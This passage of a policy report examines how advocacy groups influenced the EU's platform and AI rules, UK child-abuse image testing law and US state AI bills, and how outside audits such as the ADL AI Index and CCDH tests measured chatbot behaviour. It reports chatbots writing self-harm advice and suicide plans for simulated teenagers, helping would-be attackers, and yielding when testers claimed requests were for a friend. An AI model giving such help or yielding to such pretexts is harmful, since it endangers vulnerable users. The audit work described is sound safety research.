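The first row counts as a success only if someone might otherwise have removed the rule. That is plausible, because some politicians and copyright holders wanted platforms to search for illegal content. But defending an existing rule was easier than winning a new one. The groups did worst where their demands would have cost the platforms advertising income.

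The advocacy groups also had less influence in the final negotiations, which took place in private. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, negotiators added a power for the Commission to make very large platforms take special measures in a crisis. No earlier draft had contained it, so nobody could have commented on it. EDRi and others objected that the Commission could use the power alone and for as long as it wished. The final version limits the measures to three months at a time and requires a recommendation from the national regulators. Those limits answer part of the objection, but outsiders can't tell whether the groups or a national government secured them.

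Siapera and Farries place the groups on a spectrum from "reform" to "revolution". Reformers ask for more open recommendation systems or better treatment of neglected users, while groups at the other end want to break platforms up or end their business model. The researchers think companies and regulators probably favour the reformers because their demands look more feasible. Even so, one interviewee who had tried to get officials to consider race and gender found that the officials cared more about audits.

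The audits also appealed to civil society organisations because, as one interviewee pointed out, the rules on transparency and auditing gave them a role and so gave funders a reason to support them. Their funding was shrinking, and one organisation was about to lose a large American funder. None of the five organisations took money from platforms, though one hadn't ruled out accepting about a tenth of its budget from industry. Few such organisations could interpret the technical reports that the Act would produce, and journalists lost interest once the debate became technical.

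One of the researchers had been a director of a digital rights group, which helped them get candid answers but also meant they were studying their own side. Their interviews show how the groups understood their position but can't show who changed which clause.

### A hotline with criminal law behind it

In 1996 London's Metropolitan Police sent British internet providers a list of newsgroups, an early kind of discussion forum, that it believed carried child abuse images, and warned that it might prosecute them. Within months the providers had agreed with the police and the government to pay for a hotline, which became the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The providers needed the IWF to avoid prosecution, whereas Facebook's critics had to persuade a reluctant company to listen to them.

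Internet providers also had no reason to argue about what counted as illegal. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978 it was already a crime to make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child, and possession had been a crime since 1988. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) apply the same legal definition as a court. A provider that ignores the IWF risks a criminal charge, whereas a memorial that reports a distorted account of a concentration camp has to convince a moderator that the post is harmful.

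Each IWF report concerns one web page. An analyst checks the page, and one confirmed image is enough for the IWF to act. If the page is on a British server, the IWF tells the police and the company hosting it. If the server is abroad, the IWF passes the report to a partner hotline or the police there, which can take much longer. Until the page comes down, the IWF keeps its address on a block list, which member companies use to stop their customers from opening it. A second list contains the digital fingerprints of more than three million confirmed images.

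The block list went wrong in December 2008, when the IWF added a Wikipedia article that showed the cover of a 1976 rock album with a naked girl on it. Several large internet providers filtered that page by sending their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared machines. Thousands of people then reached Wikipedia from the same few addresses, so many British users could no longer edit it anonymously. The IWF removed the page from its list after four days, citing the image's age and wide availability. Analysts had to judge the context even though the definition was clear, and Wikipedia learned of the decision only from its effects.

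AI image generators weaken both lists. A fingerprint catches copies of a known image, but a generator produces a new image each time, and analysts have to find each one before they can list it. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Stopping the models from producing these images would be more effective.

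### Permission to test image generators

In Britain, testing whether a model could produce child abuse images was legally risky, because a tester who got one would have made an illegal image. In November 2025 the UK government promised, in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), to let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as authorised testers. The IWF welcomed the plan the same day in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

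The drafts show that the November 2025 amendment widened an existing proposal, although the evidence above makes it look like a new power won by the IWF. Writing for the government, Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that clause 63 of the bill already let ministers authorise tests for child abuse material. The new clauses replaced that clause and extended the testing to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament sets out the same change. The IWF may have influenced the original clause, but comparing drafts from the published bill onward can't show whether it did.

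The IWF's influence on the evidence is easier to see. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, relies on the IWF for its figures on AI-generated images. An organisation that supplies the figures can affect how urgent a problem looks. The government's announcement led with the rise in reports, which more than doubled from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. But each report counts a web page, and the number of AI-generated images and videos on those pages fell by 14 per cent, from 6,459 to 5,560. The images had become more extreme, with the share in the most serious legal category rising from 41 to 56 per cent. The government published all of these numbers, but put the fall in a note at the end.

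Under sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The testing must aim to find out whether someone has built or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or whether it could be used that way. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, create fines for breaches and charge testers fees to recover the government's costs.

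The Act doesn't require developers to test their models, admit outside testers or fix the faults that testers find. It also doesn't oblige ministers to make the regulations. They have had the power to do so since 29 June 2026, but there is no public sign so far that they have used it or designated anyone. The separate offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images had not come into force by August. In its factsheet, the government also assures AI developers that this offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for that purpose.

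In March 2026, before the bill passed, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) called for an AI bill that would make testing compulsory before a model goes on sale, because permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". The foundation also wanted developers to use its lists to keep known abuse images out of training data. In February, a minister asked about compulsory testing had said that no option was off the table but made no commitment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Campaigners had already told the BBC in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that the government needed to do more.

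In preparation, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written a safety protocol with Thorn, an American child protection charity. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a supporter of the amendment arguing in the House of Lords that it would help technology companies understand their own models and design out harmful results. The amendment gives legal protection to companies that want to test, without disadvantaging those that don't.

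The IWF has also lost arguments, even with powerful allies. A temporary EU law that allowed companies to scan private messages for abuse images expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament declined to extend it, partly because of privacy concerns. Google, Meta, Snap and Microsoft all protested (Internet Watch Foundation, *'Irresponsible failure'*, 2026). In November, the British regulator Ofcom said it had no power to make companies scan people's devices, which campaigners had requested (Martin, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, 2026). Ofcom did extend the use of fingerprint lists to more sites, and the IWF claims in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that its evidence shaped those rules. Almost everyone agrees about the images, but people disagree about searching private messages for them. One of Siapera and Farries's interviewees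 raised a similar worry, warning that some women's groups with platform funding wanted to weaken encryption, although domestic violence shelters depend on it.

### A thousand participants and a code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Developers don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it and invited comments from anyone interested. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024, and the Commission later put the number of participants at over 1,000.

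Civil society organisations complained that they were not equal participants. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the large developers got their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most others sent written comments or typed questions into an online tool during large meetings. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out in the spring of 2025, saying the draft did nothing to protect access to reliable information.

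The most important complaint concerned the list of risks that developers must assess. An earlier draft included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list that developers could choose whether to consider, along with other risks to people's rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act joined the protest. The final code, published that July, names four risks that every signatory with the most advanced models must assess:

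- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with serious cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide which ones are serious enough to pursue. The rights groups thus got back part of what had been removed in the third draft.

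AI safety groups did better. The final code provides for independent outside testing of the most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified tester. It also provides for reporting serious incidents to the Commission and protecting staff who raise concerns. But the developers' documents go mostly to regulators, so a museum or school can't read them.

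Archives also gained from the code. Signatories promise that their crawlers will obey websites' requests to stay away from certain pages, which many bots in Weinberg's survey had ignored. They also promise to give copyright holders someone to complain to. Creators' organisations nevertheless condemned the copyright chapter as too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

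The number of participants in a consultation is a poor measure of their influence. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, describe two consultations before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that drew more than 11,000 contributions from the public. Leaders still used their speeches mainly to promote their own countries' industries, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro argue that governments depend on AI companies for expertise at every stage of policymaking, and that civil society needs lasting funding, common methods and allies among regulators.

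Industry kept lobbying after the EU AI Act passed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. More than 100 organisations protested. Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

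The same negotiations produced a new ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Child protection groups had already been asking for such a ban. The sexualised images that Grok made in January outraged politicians, and the scandal gave the ban a majority. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the scandal accelerated calls for the ban.

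### American state laws

Influence on legislation is easier to trace in California than in most places, because outside groups can officially sponsor a bill and help draft it. Encode, a nonprofit founded by young activists, co-sponsored two bills on the most advanced AI models. The first, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

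A year later Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Encode's sponsorship is on record, but the bill also followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom accepted duties to disclose after rejecting broader duties to prevent harm. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after changes that brought it closer to California's.

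Common Sense Media, a child safety group, sponsored a California bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed a weaker chatbot law that Common Sense had stopped supporting. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure containing its rules. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December, and in January 2026 the two announced a joint one, with $10 million from OpenAI for the campaign. The joint measure included age estimation, limits on advertising to children and independent safety audits.

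The deal meant that Common Sense no longer faced a rich opponent, and it let OpenAI help write the rules it would have to follow. Common Sense had worked with OpenAI since 2024, and its AI safety institute takes money from the company's foundation. The joint text does not show how much OpenAI would have conceded without the threat of a public vote. Common Sense also kept working through the legislature, and the Assembly passed the group's chatbot bill in May.

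OpenAI treated other critics very differently. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI had issued it as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin said it demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

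OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. That explains questions about money, but not why the company needed messages about a state bill. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said that the subpoena made it impossible for the group to get insurance. The lawsuit against the advertisers' alliance GARM had also harmed the alliance before any ruling.

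In August 2025 investors and technology executives also launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. But AI companies disagree about regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, describes three federal proposals from members of Congress, none of which had passed by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

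### Definition, resources, timing and allies

The four cases differ in ways that could explain their results.

| Case | Definition of the harm | Resources | Timing | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Disputed, even among the groups | Grants and members' fees, against €97 million a year from industry | Before the first draft, but long after the platforms grew | Some members of Parliament; platforms on liability |
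| IWF | Fixed in criminal law | Fees from member companies, its own analysts and data | Before most social media existed, but after image generators spread | Police, ministers and large platforms |
| EU code | "Systemic risk", disputed throughout | Mostly staff time for comments | After the models' release, before the duties applied | Some members of Parliament |
| US state bills | Clear for child abuse, disputed for catastrophic risk | Small nonprofits with some company money, against over $100 million | Before any federal law | State legislators, parents, Anthropic |

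The IWF looks strongest on every count, which makes it hard to say which advantage mattered most. Its long start can't be the whole reason, because several of the DSA groups had also lobbied on internet law for many years. The definition probably matters more, because it spared the IWF the argument about which content is harmful, which took so much effort elsewhere, and gave companies a legal reason to cooperate. But the IWF still had its definition, money and allies when it lost on the scanning of private messages. People agreed about the harm, but the IWF's demand conflicted with other people's legal right to privacy.

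The kind of demand also seems to matter. In all four cases, lawmakers were fairly willing to require companies to disclose information or to permit outside tests. They resisted rules that would force companies to change a product or give up income, such as a full ban on tracking-based advertising, compulsory testing of image generators or strict limits on children's chatbots. The exceptions are the EU's bans on profiling minors for advertising and on AI tools that make sexual images without consent. Both bans protect people whom few politicians would want to vote against, and a company can tell fairly easily whether it is complying.

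## Tests of AI models by non-technical organisations

Anyone can question a chatbot and write down its answers, whereas lobbying depends on a legislature. Several campaign groups did this on a large scale in 2025 and 2026 through model audits, which are structured tests of an AI model's answers by an organisation outside the company that built it. These audits resemble the monitoring exercises on platforms, but an auditor doesn't have to wait for someone to post something hateful.

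### How an audit works

The auditor starts by choosing claims to test. For example, a memorial might want to know how chatbots respond to the lie that Anne Frank's diary is a forgery. It writes the lie as a sentence and decides what a good answer would contain, such as the forensic examination that confirmed the handwriting was hers.

It then turns the claim into prompts in several formats. The memorial might ask a model how strongly it agrees that the diary is a forgery, or ask an open question about who wrote it. The memorial might also bring up the lie gradually over a long conversation, paste in an article that argues for it and ask for a summary, or upload a picture of a poster.

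Next the auditor collects the answers. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so the auditor has to send each prompt many times. It should also record the date, the exact model version and whether it used the consumer app or the API, a connection that lets other software use the model directly. The app may have instructions and filters that the API lacks.

An auditor needs a written rule for scoring a model's answers. People can apply the rule, but reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so auditors often have a second AI model do the marking and ask people to check some of it. This takes less work, but the second model may have the same blind spots as the one it marks.

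Last, the auditor combines the scores, and the weights can affect the final score as much as the model's answers do. If a model scores 100 when asked whether it agrees with the lie and 20 when it summarises the article, the plain average is 60. An auditor who believes people mostly use chatbots to summarise documents might give the summaries four fifths of the weight, and the model would then score 36.

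### The ADL's AI Index

The ADL published a beta version of its AI Index on 28 January 2026. Between August and October 2025, its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models. They divided the content into "anti-Jewish", "anti-Zionist" and "extremist" categories, and then into 37 sub-categories, which include Holocaust denial and the trope that Jews are obsessed with money. They tested each category in five formats, making 15 tests: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images. If the researchers spread the chats evenly, each model had about 4,200, or about 22 for each sub-category in each format.

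Claude scored 80 out of 100 overall, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* lists the versions tested as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, but gives none for Grok.

The ADL gave AI models points for recognising harmful ideas and arguing against them. In one test, researchers gave the models an article that denied the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points in its favour. Daniel Kelley of the ADL told JNS that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. In another test, researchers uploaded a magazine cover that blamed Zionists for the 11 September attacks and asked for arguments for that claim, which many of the models supplied. Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* reports that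 Claude typically replied that such material contained "antisemitic conspiracy theories and historically inaccurate claims".

Scores varied greatly by format, with the models doing best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Grok had a perfect score on the anti-Jewish survey questions and a nearly perfect one on the anti-Zionist questions, but scored zero on five of the 15 tests. If the ADL gave all 15 tests equal weight, those two results made up almost two thirds of Grok's total, and it averaged about 9 on the other 13. An audit that used only survey questions would have rated Grok's handling of antisemitism as excellent.

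The ADL designed the tests to reflect how average users, "not bad actors", use chatbots, but some of the prompts fit that aim better than others. Few average users want talking points for Holocaust denial, and those who paste in an article denying the Holocaust may have a good reason. A teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda, for example, might want the kind of neutral summary that would lower a model's score.

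The research behind the Index also did not establish why some models did better than others, the ADL's Morgan Clark said in Adler, *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*. She thought Claude's score might reflect how seriously Anthropic takes safety. The results were becoming outdated by the time they were published. Anthropic had already replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 by November 2025, and all the large developers have released newer models since.

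### The dispute over "anti-Zionist" content

Zionism is the movement that sought a Jewish state and now supports Israel as one. Clark told Adler that the ADL's definition of antisemitism covers both anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist ideas. Researchers sometimes replaced "Jews" with "Zionists" in statements such as "The Jews caused 9/11". Gizmodo objected in its report on the Index that anti-Semitic and anti-Zionist rhetoric "are two different things".

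The ADL's method makes sense for the September 11 example. The conspiracy theory is just as false with either word, and a bigot can evade a filter for "Jews" by typing "Zionists", so a model that catches only one version has a gap worth reporting. The objection is stronger where a statement expresses a political view. Some people, including some Jews, oppose Zionism because they object to any state defined by religion or ethnicity, and a model that treats their position as a harmful theory favours one side of an ongoing dispute.

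In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published *Generating Hate*, its first large study of language models, which asked four models how far they agreed with 86 statements. The study scored opinions about Israel on the same scale as false claims about history, and the ADL acknowledged the risk of conflating factual errors with prejudice.

Developers also have a standard that favours different behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, in which a model scores higher for stating opposing views fairly. Anthropic instructs Claude not to volunteer political opinions. The table shows the results beside the Index, though the two tests used different versions of Claude.

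| Model | ADL's AI Index, out of 100 | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 94% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 57 | 89% |
| Gemini | 49 | 97% |
| Llama | 31 | 66% |
| Grok | 21 | 96% |

Grok came last on the Index and second on Anthropic's test. The two tests can conflict over Zionism, because a model scores well on the Index by rebutting a view and on Anthropic's test by explaining the view well. They need not conflict over Holocaust denial, because fairness doesn't require a model to argue for a lie.

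The choice of definition is therefore a bid for influence. If a developer trained its next model to score well on the Index, the model would learn the ADL's view of which statements deserve a rebuttal and apply it in all its conversations. Yad Vashem sought similar influence over Facebook in 2020 when it argued that Holocaust denial is hate speech, but hardly anyone outside the deniers' own circles disputed that. Users can see the Index's results for each scenario, so a reader who rejects the anti-Zionist category can still use the rest, though most people will see only the ranking.

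### Advice to teenagers and other audits

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued over its research, tested ChatGPT by posing as three 13-year-olds for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025): Bridget, who was depressed, Sophie, who wanted to lose weight, and Brad, who was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers gave each persona an account and 20 prompts. Within two minutes, ChatGPT told Bridget how to cut herself "safely", and within 65 it wrote a suicide plan. When it refused a request, the researchers could usually get an answer by claiming the information was for a friend or a presentation.

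CCDH then sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times and classified 53 per cent of the 1,200 answers as harmful. Repeating the prompts showed how consistently the model answered them but didn't make the test broader, and CCDH had written the prompts to look for problems. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of what ChatGPT tells teenagers is harmful. Because the answers came through the API, they may also have lacked some protections of the app that teenagers use.

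Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Its AI specialist Robbie Torney thought younger teenagers were especially vulnerable because chatbots feel human. The rating doesn't contradict the "53 per cent harmful" result, because it covers the whole product, while the 53 per cent comes from hard questions. A label is easier for parents to use, but it is a poor way to track change, because a product could improve a good deal, or get worse, and keep the same label.

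In a later audit, *Killer Apps*, CCDH put prompts from would-be attackers to ten chatbots. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of answers, while Claude actively discouraged the attacker in 76 per cent. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, presented the result to the New York City Council as "8 in 10", which refers to chatbots, not answers. The same announcement asked supporters for donations. Public donations keep CCDH independent of the companies, but alarming results help it raise money.

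There is less evidence on historical accuracy. UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had invented a Nazi campaign of "Holocaust by drowning". This example shows that a model can invent an atrocity, but not how often it does. The ADL's study of March 2025 asked each model each question 100 times and scored the answers from 1 to 4, with 4 the least biased. On statements about the Holocaust, Llama averaged 3.3 and the other three models 3.8 or 3.9, their best results in any category. But that test would have missed the error UNESCO worried about, because a model can reject every familiar lie on a list and still make up an event when a pupil asks for details.

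Two later audits also covered languages other than English. For a study described in The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*, researchers collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in March 2026, during the war with Iran. All four were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. This design is stronger than the Index's in one respect, because the researchers compared each model with itself in the same month, so differences between companies or versions can't explain the gap. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, checked six models' answers about American election procedures, including how the answers differed between languages.

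The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots to see whether they might push an aggrieved user towards violence (Jankowicz, 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*). ADL tested 17 open-source models, which anyone can download and run. ADL's results are harder to act on because a developer can fix its next release but can't recall the copies people already have.

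CCDH sampled pictures that users had made with Grok and estimated that about 23,000 of its sexualised images showed children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). An estimate like this measures actual harm, which test prompts can't do. CCDH could take this sample only because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X. Most chatbot conversations are private, so only the company can sample them.

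### Whether an audit has changed a model

The clearest admission came from Meta, which told CNN after CCDH's tests on violent attacks that it had taken steps to fix the problem, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta did not describe the steps, so nobody outside can check whether it changed the model, added a filter or blocked a few phrases. Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since the study, which may well have been true, but neither credited the audit with any change.

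Meta had been less accommodating about the ADL's March 2025 study, complaining that the ADL had tested an older model and that people usually ask open-ended questions, not multiple-choice ones (Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025)). According to Fox Business' *ADL issues 'urgent call' alleging anti-Israel bias*, Meta also ran the ADL's prompts on its updated model and got different answers in the two formats. An outside group had therefore got Meta to test a model with its questions, though Meta used them to dispute the finding. Meta had a point about the format, as Grok's results later confirmed. But when the ADL added open-ended questions to its Index, Llama still came second from last.

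The ADL contacted the developers of all the models in the Index. Clark said that most were very interested in the findings and the prompts, but she did not mention any changes they had made.

About seven weeks after CCDH's report complained that ChatGPT had no effective parental controls, OpenAI introduced some. But the Raine family's wrongful death lawsuit, which Nolan (2025) and many others reported, came in between and drew far more attention. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had told reporters that its work on sensitive conversations was "ongoing" (PBS). The audit may have helped, but the lawsuit gave OpenAI a stronger reason to act. Parental controls also change the product around the model and don't necessarily change the model's answers.

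Grok's handling of antisemitism got worse in July 2025, after a change that no audit had prompted. Over a holiday weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler, according to PolitiFact. A developer can alter a model's behaviour very quickly by editing a few sentences, so an audit that takes three months to run and three more to publish can't keep up.

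Repeated audits would give better evidence if the groups did not keep changing their methods. In March 2025 the ADL reported that GPT and Claude were particularly biased against Israel. Ten months later, in its Index, it praised Claude's "exceptional" handling of anti-Zionist theories. Claude may have improved, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. In the first study Claude refused to answer several questions about Israel, and the ADL left refusals out of its averages and suspected that they might be a form of bias. In the Index, a refusal with an explanation scored well.

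CCDH's figures for ChatGPT and children are also hard to compare across years. Newsroom America, which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reported on 23 November 2026 that 41 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children were harmful, and 82 per cent when testers used simple tricks to get round refusals. The 2025 figure of 53 per cent falls between the two, so ChatGPT could appear to have improved or got much worse. The right comparison depends on how many of the 60 prompts in 2025 used such tricks, and on whether CCDH used the same prompts again.

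Tests of GPT-5 show how much the choice of comparison matters. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that CCDH found GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful answers than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and blamed a new training method called safe completion. The older method trained models either to answer or to refuse, while safe completion trains them to give as much help as they safely can, so they may answer part of a risky question. OpenAI reported that the change made its models both safer and more helpful. Both findings can be true, because CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length with o3, an earlier reasoning model.

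Independent evidence supports CCDH on the direction of change. Intelligibberish's *Newer AI Models Are Becoming Less Safe, Not More* (2026) summarises a study in which Casey Ford, Madison Van Doren and Emily Dix put the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four companies' models. They gathered 82,256 human ratings and found that GPT-5 gave in to the prompts more often than GPT-4o had. Because the prompts stayed the same, the difference reflects a change in the models, not in the test. The campaign groups could easily reuse prompts in this way.

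Public scores can also lose their effect. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating of how much developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Unless the criteria became much stricter, developers responded to the first rating and then lost interest, much as the platforms did after 2020 in the EU's tests of hate speech removal.

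### How to isolate the effect of an audit

If the ADL repeated its Index with identical prompts and every score rose, the audit might not have caused any of the improvement. Developers replace their models every few months, and a more capable model usually answers history questions better and is better at recognising propaganda. Companies also run their own safety tests and respond to lawsuits, regulators and journalists. Published prompts can also end up in the next model's training text. The model may then answer those prompts perfectly but still fail if a user words the question differently.

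The ADL could tell these explanations apart by withholding some of its prompts and results. It would test all 37 sub-categories, then publish the prompts and results for about half of them, chosen at random. After the companies released new models, it would test them on three sets of questions: the published prompts, newly worded prompts on the published topics, and the prompts on the withheld topics. Markers would score the old and new answers together, without knowing which model wrote each one. The figures below are invented.

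| Questions | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Published topics, new wording | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| Withheld topics | 50 | 62 | 12 |

Nobody outside the ADL knew about the withheld topics, so the 12-point gain on them is the best estimate of general progress. The published topics gained 18 points when the prompts were reworded, which leaves 6 points attributable to the audit. The published prompts themselves gained a further 12 points, but this has no practical benefit because the model had only learned those particular questions.

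The design would underestimate the audit's effect if a company responded to the published half by improving its handling of antisemitism in general, because the withheld half would improve too. Every prompt also passes through the company's servers, so a company that recognised the ADL's account could find the withheld questions in its records. The ADL would have to use accounts that nobody could connect with it. Withholding results would also be wrong where a delay could lead to deaths, as it could if CCDH found that a chatbot writes suicide plans for children. The method suits questions of historical accuracy better, and memorials have most to gain from it.

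### Outside and inside access

All these groups tested products that the public could already use. They could not see the training text, pre-release test results or records of real conversations, and they were usually too late to affect the model they tested. In March 2025 the ADL asked developers to work with academics, civil society and governments to test models before release, and gave the US government's early tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as an example.

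In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders inside access, but they were technical evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that measures how capable AI models are, placed six of its staff at Anthropic with access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI made agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and it describes these agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

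Part of the reason is skill, since a historian at a memorial would not know how to use a model's internal records. Subject matter is probably another. Kelley told JNS that AI companies concentrate on catastrophic harms, such as help with bombs or chemical weapons, and thought this was one reason all six models did worst on extremism. Britain's new power to authorise tests for abuse images is an exception, but it covers material that is already criminal.

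Working from outside also has advantages. CCDH can publish without a company's permission or redactions, and it tests roughly what a teenager would see. An evaluator inside a company depends on an agreement that the company may decide not to renew, as Meta did with its American fact-checkers.

The ADL has proposed that expert groups write the test questions and keep them up to date, and that developers and independent evaluators run them before each release. A memorial could then influence a model before the public saw it, without hiring any engineers. But it would have to decide who holds the questions. A developer that has them can train its model to pass, but if only an evaluator such as METR has them, the memorial depends on that evaluator having access to the model and being willing to spend time on history.

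## Experiments that put outside views into model behaviour

An audit finds faults in a finished model, but the developer has already described what a good answer looks like in its behaviour document. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have run experiments in which outsiders influenced these documents or the training based on them. How much outsiders can gain this way depends on how much a sentence in such a document changes what a model writes.

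### From a sentence to an answer

A developer has to turn a sentence in a behaviour document into training examples before it can affect a model. Suppose one rule in the document is to correct a false premise before answering a question. The developer gets an AI model to invent situations where the rule matters, such as a pupil asking who forged Anne Frank's diary. The model drafts an answer to each question, then rewrites the draft with the rule in its prompt. After training on thousands of these examples, the model tends to correct false premises in new questions too.

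The document also guides the ranking of answers in post-training, because the AI model that compares them can check each one against the text. When Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, it explained that it uses Claude for both jobs. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), an interview with one of the constitution's lead authors, describes it as a 20,000-word document used directly in training.

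Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that usually runs up to three months ahead of the models. Training may lag behind an update, accidentally teach the wrong thing or miss unusual cases. An outsider who gets a sentence into the Spec has changed OpenAI's target, but the models may not reach it.

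The sentence's place in the Spec also determines whether users can override it. A memorial might want ChatGPT to correct Holocaust denial every time, but the Spec treats truthfulness as a default, which a user can change with an explicit instruction, such as a request for a denier's speech in a play. To prevent that, the memorial would need a hard rule that no user can override, and OpenAI keeps such rules mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine the order in which the model obeys OpenAI, developers and users.

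### How far the training carries

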